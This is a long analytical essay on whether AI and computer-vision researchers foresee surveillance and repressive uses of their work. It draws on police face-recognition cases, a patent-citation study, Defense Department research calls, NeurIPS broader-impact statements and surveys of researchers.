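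British police have been more open about their methods. London's Metropolitan Police first used live face recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, during an anti-immigration march, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Statewatch (2026) reports that the force scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026 and made 44 arrests, about one per 39,000 scans. The force's commissioner told The Record that the cameras had produced only 12 false alerts in 2025.

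Searching a crowd for a wanted rapist is ordinary police work, even at a political gathering. The London force came closer to repressive use in January 2024, when it compared images from marches about Palestine and Israel with its custody photographs. Biometric Update's *London police deploy facial recognition during Palestine and Israel protests* reports that the police were looking partly for people with offensive placards. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2026) stated in February that it had never run face recognition on footage of protesters.

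The best-established Russian case is older. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested alone in the Moscow metro, riding a train with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him a week later. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could not directly prove that they had used it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2023 that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly.

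Few protesters can rely on a court to draw this inference. According to *An end to privacy*, police often do not tell the people they arrest whether face recognition led to the arrest. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 hid behind umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras, which is good evidence that they feared face recognition but not that the police were using it.

### Whether the papers contributed

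Rahim's petition names CP Plus as the supplier of the van used in Delhi and Dimension NXG as the supplier of smart glasses that recognise faces. Nothing on the public record connects either company, or the systems that ICE and the London police use, with the disguised-face paper, the drone paper or the UCLA images. A company with a commercial face-recognition system would have had little use for 4,000 pictures of 25 people. This doesn't prove that the research went unused, since companies rarely disclose which research they used, though their patents sometimes do.

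Tufekci's main forecast nevertheless came true. She expected states to do this with their own data, and the Delhi police did search a protest crowd using a police database. It is not known whether their software can recognise people in masks. William Tharien, a student who joined the protests, told Inzamam and Kar that police had detained students at a metro station after recognising them from footage by their bags or their style of mask. If he is right, the officers got around the disguises without the method in Singh's paper. The protesters in Delhi would probably have faced the same surveillance if Singh and colleagues had never published it.

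EMBERS was different because the research project was itself the deployed system. Analysts in several branches of the US government used its forecasts while the team was still improving it, so the researchers knew their users and their sponsor's purpose, much as Camelot's staff had. How those users would act on a forecast remained uncertain, and the public record does not show any repressive use.

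Research can also reach the police through a researcher's career. Amarjot Singh is a founder of Skylark Labs, which makes AI for drones. He probably wrote the two papers, since the name and field match and a Happenstance profile lists Cambridge academics in his network. In 2024 the Indian drone maker ideaForge announced that it would combine its drones with Skylark's software to detect suspicious people and dangerous situations. The software runs on the drone itself and needs no internet connection, as Singh had wanted for his face-recognition method in 2017.

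DroneVideos' *IdeaForge And Skylark Labs Launch $35M AI-Powered Drone Ecosystem* describes a later and larger deal between the two companies. ideaForge's customers include Indian state police forces, and its drones have monitored crowds at large religious gatherings, according to NITI Aayog's *How a Student Hovercraft Project Became India's Defence-Tech Backbone*. There is no evidence that the drones over Jantar Mantar carried Skylark's software.

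## What papers and patents reveal about surveillance uses

Patent applicants often cite the research behind their inventions, so patents can show who used a paper after publication. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford University, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and four colleagues used these citations to trace how three decades of computer-vision research was used. They released *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* in 2023, and Nature published the final version in June 2025.

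### Reading papers and patents by hand

The team took papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential meeting, and used a citation database to find patents that cited them. Manual checks found that more than 99 per cent of these links were correct, but that the database missed about a fifth of the real ones. The team kept only papers cited by at least one patent, which left more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. Their percentages therefore describe only research cited in patents and may not hold for computer vision as a whole.

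Researchers drew 100 papers at random from the later years, each with a patent that cited it. Six people, some of them computer vision specialists, read these documents line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of data about people that each document dealt with. They classed a method for recognising faces under body parts, a method for tracking shoppers under whole bodies, and a method for labelling the contents of an office photograph under human spaces.

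In the published version, according to Nature Asia (2025), 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. The preprint breaks down the same totals:

| Most specific data the document dealt with | Papers (%) | Patents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Spaces where people live or work | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1 | 5 |
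| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9 | 13 |
| Only things other than people | 1 | 1 |

Human spaces is the most debatable category, because a program can find the chairs in an office without observing anyone. Excluding that category lowers the share of papers that dealt with people to 72 per cent.

### The word list

The team could not read all 23,000 patents this closely, so they searched the rest for keywords. During the hand reading they had noted words that signalled an interest in people. For each word they checked ten random patents containing it, and dropped the word if it often meant something else. They dropped "store", for example, because patents mostly use it for storing data. The final list has 57 terms, including "surveillance", "prison", "enemy" and "ethnicity", but also "hand", "office", "friend" and "recommend".

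A patent counted as a surveillance patent if its abstract or main text contained at least one word from a list. More than 11,000 patents, roughly half of the total, met this test. A paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one of these patents cited it.

The team compared papers from the 1990s with papers from the 2010s, leaving out 2018 and 2019 because patents typically appear three to four years after the research. Patents cited 664 of the conference's papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited 50 per cent of those. For the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and the share was 79 per cent. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents thus rose from about 330 to about 1,840, more than fivefold. Most of that growth came from a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers cited by any patent, while the higher share added a factor of about 1.6.

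The share found with the word list is probably too high, because patents are long and one may contain "hand" or "office" without having much to do with people. Checking only ten patents per word could also miss misleading words, since a word that misled in a quarter of patents would pass all ten checks about 6 per cent of the time.

The counting rule also favours papers that many patents cite. If half of all patents contain a listed word, a paper cited by one patent has a 50 per cent chance of being counted, but a paper cited by three has a chance of about 88 per cent (1 − 0.5³). The share could therefore rise between decades just because more patents cited each paper. Papers from the 1990s have had longer to collect citations, which has the opposite effect, so it is unclear how much this matters.

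The team also found evidence for the trend that does not depend on the list. Between the two decades, words like "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" in paper titles gave way to words like "person" and "action". Researchers had evidently turned towards analysing people, whatever the exact number of surveillance patents.

### How much of this is surveillance

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. They do so because scholars of surveillance argue that people who might be watched censor themselves, even if the observer means no harm. But this argument applies to cameras that people know or suspect are there, not to patents in a company's files.

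Companies patent many inventions that they never build. A citation does not prove that an invention depended on the paper, because applicants also cite research to explain how their idea differs from it. Many of the patents matched by the keyword list have no connection with a state. Patents for a car that brakes for pedestrians and a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it would both qualify, because they would contain the words "pedestrian" and "face".

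The hand reading might have separated such products from policing. The team did sort the stated purposes into "soft influence", such as targeted advertising, and "hard control", such as border patrols. But papers and patents described their purposes too inconsistently, so the team published figures only for the kind of data. In a Nature commentary, the scholar Jathan Sadowski wrote of an "intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications" by the military, police and companies. The study's examples support him, but its counts do not show how much of the research went to the police rather than to shops.

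Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a narrower definition in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 for six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person on different cameras. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5 per cent, mentioned at least one of the tasks. Even with general terms such as "video surveillance" added, the share would have stayed below 7 per cent.

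The gap between 5.5 and 90 per cent comes mainly from what each team counted. Acharya and colleagues included papers that no patent cites, and excluded general tasks such as finding objects in a picture, which appeared in about half of the papers from 2019. They called their count conservative. One of their examples shows that general research also contributes to surveillance. The most cited paper of 2019 on recognising people across cameras tracked shoppers in a supermarket, and its good results came largely from general improvements in training neural networks.

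The narrow count is more useful for judging foresight, because a warning based on the broad count would fit nearly every paper. Someone who writes a program to count crowds can easily foresee that police could use it at a demonstration. Acharya and colleagues named this use, and pointed out that software for detecting disguised faces could expose journalists and activists. Someone who develops a method for sharpening blurred images can foresee only that some agency might one day use it on a picture of somebody.

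### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues also found that researchers often refer to people as "objects". One paper on recognising actions defined "objects" to include human body parts as well as the things people handled. Another, on a surveillance system, used "moving object" because the system might follow vehicles and animals as well as people. A third referred only to classifying objects, but the tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting".

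Myra Cheng, a member of the study's team, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people "objects" makes it easier to separate a method from its effects on them. That may be so, but a program that draws a box around anything in a picture needs a general word for what is in the box, and engineers would probably have chosen "object" even if nobody had wanted to hide anything. The study shows how common the wording is but cannot show why any particular author used it.

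A search of papers for words about people will miss research that was tested on photographs of pedestrians but described in terms of objects. Kalluri and colleagues think their figures are too low for this reason. They also suggest that the wording hides surveillance from some researchers in the field. If they are right, some authors may not have thought of their work as surveillance.

### Whether the authors anticipated these uses

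This fits poorly with the team's boldest claim. Kalluri and colleagues counted only uses stated in the papers and patents, and argued in the preprint that these uses were therefore "fully anticipated by authors". On this view, researchers cannot blame bad actors for misusing innocent work.

The claim is strongest for the 100 papers that the team read. In 71 of them the authors worked on human bodies or body parts, and must have known it. But knowing that a method finds faces is different from foreseeing that an interior ministry will use it to find demonstrators. In one paper, the researchers listed "people monitoring in public areas" among the applications, along with checking identities for security. This comes close to foresight, since it specifies the act and the place, but not who would monitor whom. The team noted that patents spelled out such applications more often than papers did.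 One patent proposed automatically patrolling remote stretches of the American border.

For the thousands of papers that Kalluri and colleagues sorted by computer, the label doesn't show what the researchers expected, because it depends entirely on the patents that cite each paper. Suppose a doctoral student publishes a tracking method in 2012, and a security company cites it in a patent filed in 2014 that contains the word "prison". The word shows what the company had in mind two years after the student published, but not what the student expected. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that don't mention people but are cited by patents that explicitly describe monitoring them. Their preprint also acknowledges that researchers contributed "whether cognizant of and attentive to its downstream consequences or not".

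Patents are better evidence of what the applicants foresaw, because they are dated and usually describe a use before it happens. The applicants are sometimes the researchers themselves, because universities and companies patent their own work. Trinity College Dublin lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as the institutions with the most research linked to surveillance patents. Comparing papers with patents by the same authors would test the claim much better and show whether researchers tell a patent office about uses that they leave out of their papers.

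Researchers ought to know more about the possible uses of their work once patents cite it, because patents are public and anyone can look up which ones cite a paper. A group that has worked on tracking people for ten years can find out what companies proposed to do with its early results. If it has never looked, the harms it failed to foresee begin to resemble the "willfully unforeseen" harms that the Computing Community Consortium's task force described.

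### What influential papers leave out

Machine-learning researchers rarely wrote about harm before AI conferences began asking them to. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers published at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality its authors presented as desirable.

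Performance appeared in 96 of the papers and novelty in 77, while none mentioned justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention a need in society, and only 4 argued rigorously that their work was connected to one. Ninety-eight papers did not refer to any possible harm, one mentioned the possibility, and another discussed it.

The sample is made up of highly cited papers from general machine-learning conferences, so it may differ from computer vision, and many of the papers concern mathematics or methods with no obvious victim. It also predates the conferences' requirements. Still, two papers in a hundred is so few that sampling is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear what the figure means for foresight, because conference papers have strict page limits and authors write them to please reviewers. A researcher who had worried about misuse had good reason to use the space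 for results instead.

Birhane and colleagues also tried labelling the papers automatically, but keyword searches and simple classifiers missed subtly expressed values. Three of these researchers later worked on the patent study, which depended on keywords for its largest counts. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looks for values in many more kinds of computing research, but it covers only abstracts, which have the least room to mention a danger. Planned follow-up work would cover introductions and full papers, and examine whether the values vary with who paid for the research.

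### What military sponsors tell applicants

Funding documents can show what researchers knew about a sponsor's purposes before they began. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 US Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They used search tools and statistical sorting to find those about AI, then read a selection closely.

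The US Department of Defense defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but its calls for basic research proposals often describe military uses. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research required a link to long-term national security needs and offered to train students for the defence workforce. In a call for basic research at historically Black colleges, the Army explained that laser sensing could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" to accept the money and still regard their work as unconnected to war.

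Carnegie Mellon, second on Trinity's list, received 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to a presentation the university gave in 2023. In debating the ethics of this money, its computer scientists have distinguished weapons research from other military research. The non-weapons category has included Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, on the grounds that the university did not fit weapons to it.

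Some calls for research proposals come closer to watching civilians than artillery targeting does, which is warfare rather than repression. In March 2010 DARPA, which had paid for the Thai village studies under an earlier name, asked for a camera that would ride on a ground robot and recognise actions such as a person leaving a building or a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. It would learn what was normal in a place and send soldiers a text message about anything of interest. One illustration showed the system predicting that a boy who approached a soldier with a box would hand it over. In 2022 DARPA was still asking for help with "pattern of life" analysis, which means learning people's routines to detect departures from them.

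Applicants for these programmes had read a description of the user, the place and the people under observation, which is much more than a conference paper usually contains. It is unclear whether they took it seriously, a question Wolf and Jorgensen had also asked about the Thailand proposals. Some scientists probably treat the military passages as a formality. The calls also show only what the department hoped to buy, and Widder and colleagues, who openly oppose the military's influence on universities, present their selection as indicative. They suggest also studying the grants actually awarded. Since papers usually acknowledge their funding, such a study could match each paper with the call its authors answered.

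## Broader-impact statements at AI conferences

Birhane and colleagues found almost no mention of harm in 100 influential machine-learning papers, but those papers all appeared before conferences began asking authors to discuss it. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, told everyone submitting a paper to include a broader-impact statement, a passage on the work's possible social effects, good and bad. NeurIPS accepted 1,898 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, and the statements in the accepted papers are public. Because AI researchers wrote them before they could know what others would do with the work, the statements are unusually good evidence of what the researchers foresaw, or at least of what they were willing to put in print.

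### What the 2020 rule required

A group of computer scientists proposed in 2018 that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the negative effects of their work. The NeurIPS chairs adopted a version of the idea because the field's influence was growing. They wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021).

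The rule was easy to satisfy because the statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors who thought it did not apply to them could simply say so. The conference's template suggested four topics: who might benefit, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method relied on biases in the data. None of these topics directly covered who might misuse a system that worked.

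The conference's advice to authors, quoted in the blog post *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, included a sentence for theoretical papers to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." For other papers, it included a template with blanks for a positive effect, a negative effect and the result of a failure. According to the advice, reviewers would not reject a paper because of its statement alone.

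### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The team classed 185 statements, or 10 per cent, as opt-outs, though 74 short statements were hard to classify. A quarter of theory papers had opt-out statements, compared with 2 per cent of applications papers, a category that includes computer vision.

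Vision researchers nearly always wrote a statement, but theirs averaged only 166 words, compared with 340 in language processing. Much of this gap comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which had a statement of 4,337 words. Without it, the language average falls to 223. Health papers averaged 265. The vision statements were short even though Kalluri and colleagues linked computer vision to thousands of surveillance patents. Length is a rough measure of thought, however, since a researcher could name a police use in one sentence.

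The GPT-3 statement used the unlimited space to discuss misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, but few university groups could assign people to such work.

Most authors wrote more readily about benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, along with 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". A fifth of the statements, including some that had opted out, contained no synonym of "negative". The team called the method crude because it misses implied effects. A statement could predict that hospitals or secret police will use a method, implying a benefit or a harm, without containing any of the listed words.

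The word "surveillance" occurs 79 times in the collection of 1,898 statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy" and 641 for "bias" and "biases" together. At most 79 statements, or about 4 per cent, therefore contain the word, and the real share is probably lower because some authors will have used it more than once. The share that considered surveillance could be higher, since authors can also describe it in other terms, such as tracking or monitoring. But an author who uses the word has not necessarily said who would watch whom.

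Mentions of "privacy" in broader-impact statements are a poor measure of whether researchers anticipate repressive uses, since the word often refers to a different danger. A team may worry that an attacker could extract patients' records from a model trained on hospital data, which has little to do with a government watching its opponents.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely. Bias came up in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, and privacy in 19 per cent (58 statements). They included surveillance under privacy rather than treating it as a separate theme. If the sample resembled the whole collection, at most about a dozen of the 300 statements contained the word "surveillance". They also found a one-line warning about military use.

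The statements varied widely in how specific they were. Ashurst and colleagues quote one that said only that the method "brings risk". In another, the researchers expected no ethical problems beyond those "well understood by now". Some covered only the next six months, although patents that cite a paper usually take years to appear. A researcher could have written any of these in good faith, but nobody could later check whether the author was right.

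Where the authors worked may also have limited what they foresaw. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution. Only ten had an author in South America and three in Africa, so people in those regions had almost no part in predicting how governments there might use the results. Statements by authors working only in the United States averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for those in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that language or different approaches to AI ethics might explain the difference. Researchers in China also have reason to be careful about describing what their police might do, but statement length cannot show whether this affected what they wrote.

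### How long it took them

Many authors wrote quickly, which helps to explain why the statements were so short. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. The great majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. About 84 per cent had written it without help from anyone outside the team.

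More than three-quarters of respondents believed that the statements played no part in reviewers' decisions, and almost 90 per cent thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it", and another complained of "one more burden" on overworked researchers. But some found the exercise valuable because it made them think about the effects of their research. Ninety-two per cent said that examples of good statements would have helped.

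Abuhamad and Rheault distributed the survey through social media and research mailing lists, so the respondents may have held stronger views than most authors. The finding about time is still plausible, because two hours is plenty of time to write seven sentences. A team would need much longer to ask a human rights lawyer, or someone who had been arrested at a demonstration, what the police might do with the method.

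### From statement to checklist

The separate statement was mandatory for only one year. The chairs of the 2021 conference reviewed a survey of authors, discussions at a workshop and similar rules elsewhere, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. They decided to extend the checklist approach, which the conference had used since 2019 to help others reproduce its results (NeurIPS, 2021). The new checklist asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The accompanying guidelines asked them to consider whether their data identified people or encoded bias against protected groups (NeurIPS, 2021).

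The change removed the requirement for a separate section and gave authors a reason to write less about harm, because that discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with results instead.

The current NeurIPS (2026) handbook still requires every paper to include a completed checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and they justify the answer. The examples of malicious or unintended uses include surveillance, disinformation and fake profiles. The guidance also asks authors to consider harm from errors, from misuse, and from technology that works correctly and is used as intended. The last of these would include a face recogniser that correctly picks a masked demonstrator out of a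 crowd.

Authors should point out any "direct path" to a harmful application, but they do not have to mention every imaginable use. For example, they need not say that a general method for training neural networks might help someone make fake videos faster. This is a sensible way to prevent empty warnings, but it leaves authors to judge how direct the path is, and they may be the least likely to know.

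*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak et al., 2026) compares ten methods of survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death. The team used the exemption in its checklist, answering "not applicable" because it saw no direct link between a comparison of methods and any harm. Criminologists use survival analysis to estimate how soon released prisoners will be arrested again, and a parole board could act on such an estimate. The answer seems reasonable, since repeating this in every paper about survival analysis would tell readers little. But "not applicable" doesn't show whether a team considered such uses and dismissed them or never thought of them.

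Authors also declare in the checklist that they have followed the conference's code of ethics. The code tells researchers to consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and says that nobody should use surveillance to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics. Consulting local law offers little protection where the law is as lax as Russia's was when the police traced Nikolay Glukhin. The code also strongly discourages work that "could be used to deny people rights to privacy, speech" and other freedoms. Taken literally, this would discourage most facial recognition research.

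### When discussion became optional

Most authors did not write a statement once it was no longer required. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the papers from the 2021 conference for phrases such as "societal impact" and "broader impact" and found discussions of impact in 768 of them, or 32.9 per cent. In 2020, 90 per cent of papers had included a statement that was more than an opt-out.

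The search may have missed some discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 remaining papers and found no discussion in them. But if a fifth of the 1,566 had contained one, a random dozen would still have included none about 7 per cent of the time. The true share in 2021 could therefore have been well above a third, but it was almost certainly far below 90 per cent.

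The team then read 231 randomly chosen discussions. In 33 (14 per cent), the authors wrote that "malicious", "nefarious" or similar users might exploit the work. If a third of accepted papers contained a discussion and a seventh of those mentioned such users, about one accepted paper in twenty did so. The authors tended to repeat the same few examples, mainly fake videos, fake news and surveillance that invades privacy.

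One team came fairly close to foreseeing a repressive use, warning that their algorithm could become "a tool to identify minorities and discriminate against them". They named the targets and the act, but not who would do it. They wrote that someone should ensure that nobody could use the method for any harmful purpose, without saying who or how. Another team, in a paper on analysing video, wrote only that others could use their approach for "a variety of purposes beyond our control".

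The term "malicious users" also fits repressive use badly. The police departments that bought PredPol's forecasts were lawful customers with an ordinary purpose, and their officers did not think of themselves as malicious. A researcher looking for malicious users may think of hackers and forgers and overlook a city government. Singh made a similar mistake when he imagined that the police would use his disguised-face method only on criminals.

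Some authors also left the problem to the people who would apply the method, and usually advised them only to take care. Others argued that their paper shared the problems of its whole field and added no new ones. In a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the researchers acknowledged general concerns about fairness and privacy but did not expect their work to add to them. This may be true of any single paper, but if everyone in the field makes the same argument, nobody has to deal with the problem.

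Only 26 of the 231 discussions proposed a way to reduce a harm, and the authors had carried one out in only five. One of the five teams had reduced its method's environmental impact by cutting the computing power it needed. Researchers can make this kind of change themselves, but they cannot control how a police force uses a published algorithm.

Researchers in natural language processing have their own checklist, which covers data, computing costs and potential impacts. Authors had long completed it when they submitted papers for review, but readers could not see their answers. Since the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can now compare those answers with the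 paper.

### The dispute over the statements

Defenders of impact statements mostly argue that writing them makes researchers think. Jack Poulson, who founded the technology watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", according to a 2020 news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The NeurIPS statements give this some support, since three-quarters of the theory papers included a real attempt when a one-sentence opt-out was allowed. But a statement doesn't show that the rule made its writer think, because a researcher who had already thought about harm would produce the same text.

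*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes impact statements as a kind of guide to new technology for readers outside the field, and argues that data scientists can no longer assume their research does more good than harm. Ashurst and colleagues add that a large collection of statements shows which dangers the field recognises and which it neglects. Surveillance, for example, rarely appears in their own counts. The statements are especially useful for judging foresight because they are dated and public, and nobody can revise them after a scandal. If a police force misuses a method from 2020, anyone can look up whether its authors had warned of it.

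Critics doubt that authors can know enough to make useful predictions. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to judge social effects. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford favour better ways of anticipating harm, but even they write in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) that predicting harms is "by no means trivial". The objection is persuasive for a theorem about optimisation, whose eventual users nobody can list, but much less so for a program that tracks people from one camera to the next, because its likely buyers include the police. Requiring more from the second kind of paper would answer much of the complaint, and the "direct path" guidance is a step towards this.

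Critics also argue that authors do better by being bland. Writing that an interior ministry could use the method against demonstrators gives reviewers something to object to and reporters something to quote, whereas writing that any technology can be misused does not. To counter this, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its guidelines for papers on datasets and evaluation that they should generally reward authors for being open about potential harm. But reviewers have no influence over an author's employer. In 2020, 39 per cent of the papers had at least one author at a company, and Ashurst and colleagues note that researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks that do not threaten their own or their organisation's interests.

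Another fear is that authors will write the statements by rote. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents predicted in 2020 that the statements would become "pro forma" because authors could copy ideas from earlier papers. A year later, Liu and colleagues found a short list of stock harms, as one would expect if authors were copying, although authors who thought independently might also settle on fake videos and surveillance. The request for examples makes the problem harder to solve, because the examples authors need to learn what a good statement looks like also make it easier to write one without thinking.

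Better guidance and incentives might still improve the statements. Ashurst and colleagues caution against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had little warning and few examples. NeurIPS replaced the rule before anyone could see whether later statements would be better or merely more uniform.

### Statements and later uses

The studies so far describe what authors wrote and how long they took, but none seems to have checked whether the authors' predictions came true. The closest follow-up, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), compared versions of 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical problems and that were later resubmitted. It found that 83 per cent left the problem alone or changed only the wording.

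Enough time has passed to test the 2020 statements. Ashurst and colleagues published the full collection, and patents citing those papers have had six years to appear. Researchers could start with the 96 computer-vision papers and record which authors named a surveillance use, which mentioned misuse only in general terms and which did neither. People who had not seen the statements could then look for later uses in patents, procurement records and court cases. The study would have to include papers whose authors did not mention surveillance, because otherwise it could measure how often warnings came true but not how many uses the authors missed.

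## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

In an anonymous survey or a private interview, researchers can admit things they would leave out of a signed impact statement written for reviewers, such as never having thought about misuse. In one survey, nearly a thousand researchers said that authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control people deserved serious concern. Far fewer have answered questions about their own projects, and those who have mostly say misuse is important but not something they regularly think about.

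### Worry about authoritarian rulers

The best-known figure on authoritarian uses comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They offered payment to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 per cent. They asked 1,345 randomly chosen respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved.

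Seventy-three per cent of respondents thought the prospect of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Only the spread of false information (86 per cent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent) drew that level of concern from more respondents.

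Grace and colleagues could not tell whether respondents chose "extreme concern" because they thought a scenario was likely or because they thought it would be terrible. The question also did not mention respondents' own work, so someone who builds face-recognition software could choose "extreme concern" while thinking of somebody else's product.

The list itself may have suggested the idea to respondents. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, none of which was for state surveillance or repression. The largest were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent).

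Some worries about governments probably ended up in other categories. The team defined malicious use as harm by criminals or members of the public, but their example answer listed "armed forces" among the bad actors. Another answer, which they classed as uncritical use, mentioned using AI to predict crime. The categories for privacy, concentration of power and manipulation together cover less than 10 per cent of answers, and many of those will have been about companies.

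People name fewer worries when they can choose only one. O'Donovan and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible harms, and 77 per cent selected misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). Fewer than 9 per cent named it as their greatest worry. If concern about authoritarian rulers fell in the same proportion, about 8 per cent of researchers would have named it, making it one of the largest categories. This comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Still, it suggests that researchers take repression seriously when someone else raises it but seldom think of it first, which matters because they usually have to think of a repressive use unprompted to foresee it.

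Both surveys may have attracted people with stronger opinions than most. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but 5.3 per cent finished it and the analysis covers 4.3 per cent. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, argued in an October 2025 *FAQ* that its own methods were stronger because it paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored that invitation because she does not usually answer emails like that from strangers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond. She also pointed out that the survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers who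 work on surveillance would be easier to find.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 73 per cent figure therefore reflects opinion from three years ago.

### Misuse of one's own systems

Two surveys from spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, dealt more directly with researchers' own decisions. Both surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Of those who took a side, 59 per cent agreed, including 74 per cent of women and 53 per cent of men.

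The 327 respondents had each published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and made up about 5 per cent of those eligible. The team advertised partly on Twitter, and 58 per cent of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association. Only 3 per cent were in China, compared with 9 per cent of members, so the survey shows little about how researchers there see these questions.

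Michael and colleagues left respondents to decide what counts as "easily" and "harmful", so a researcher could agree with the statement and still believe that it did not apply to any system in their own lab. The team also asked whether it is inherently unethical to develop software that predicts people's emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation, and 48 per cent of respondents said it is. A government that punishes homosexuality would have an obvious use for such software. Some respondents objected that the question should not have combined passing moods with sexual orientation, so it is hard to tell what respondents were agreeing to.

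Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers about dual use through an anonymous online form for *Thorny Roses*. They told respondents that dual use meant the intentional use of a task for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Seventy-seven per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always.

These percentages come from only 48 people, so the true shares could be quite different. Among these respondents, about 37 called dual use important and about 22 often thought about it, so at least 15 or so thought it important but didn't often think about it. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution, taken by 23 per cent, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, though they did not explain how they could tell. One respondent hoped that "niche tasks" could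 not be generalised into something harmful.

A few respondents were more specific. One described asking, "How could a corporation or government use this to surveil people?" The respondent was asking about a particular tool and specified both a user and an act, so the question comes closer to foresight than anything in the larger surveys. But it is still a question, and answering it would require identifying which people the government would watch.

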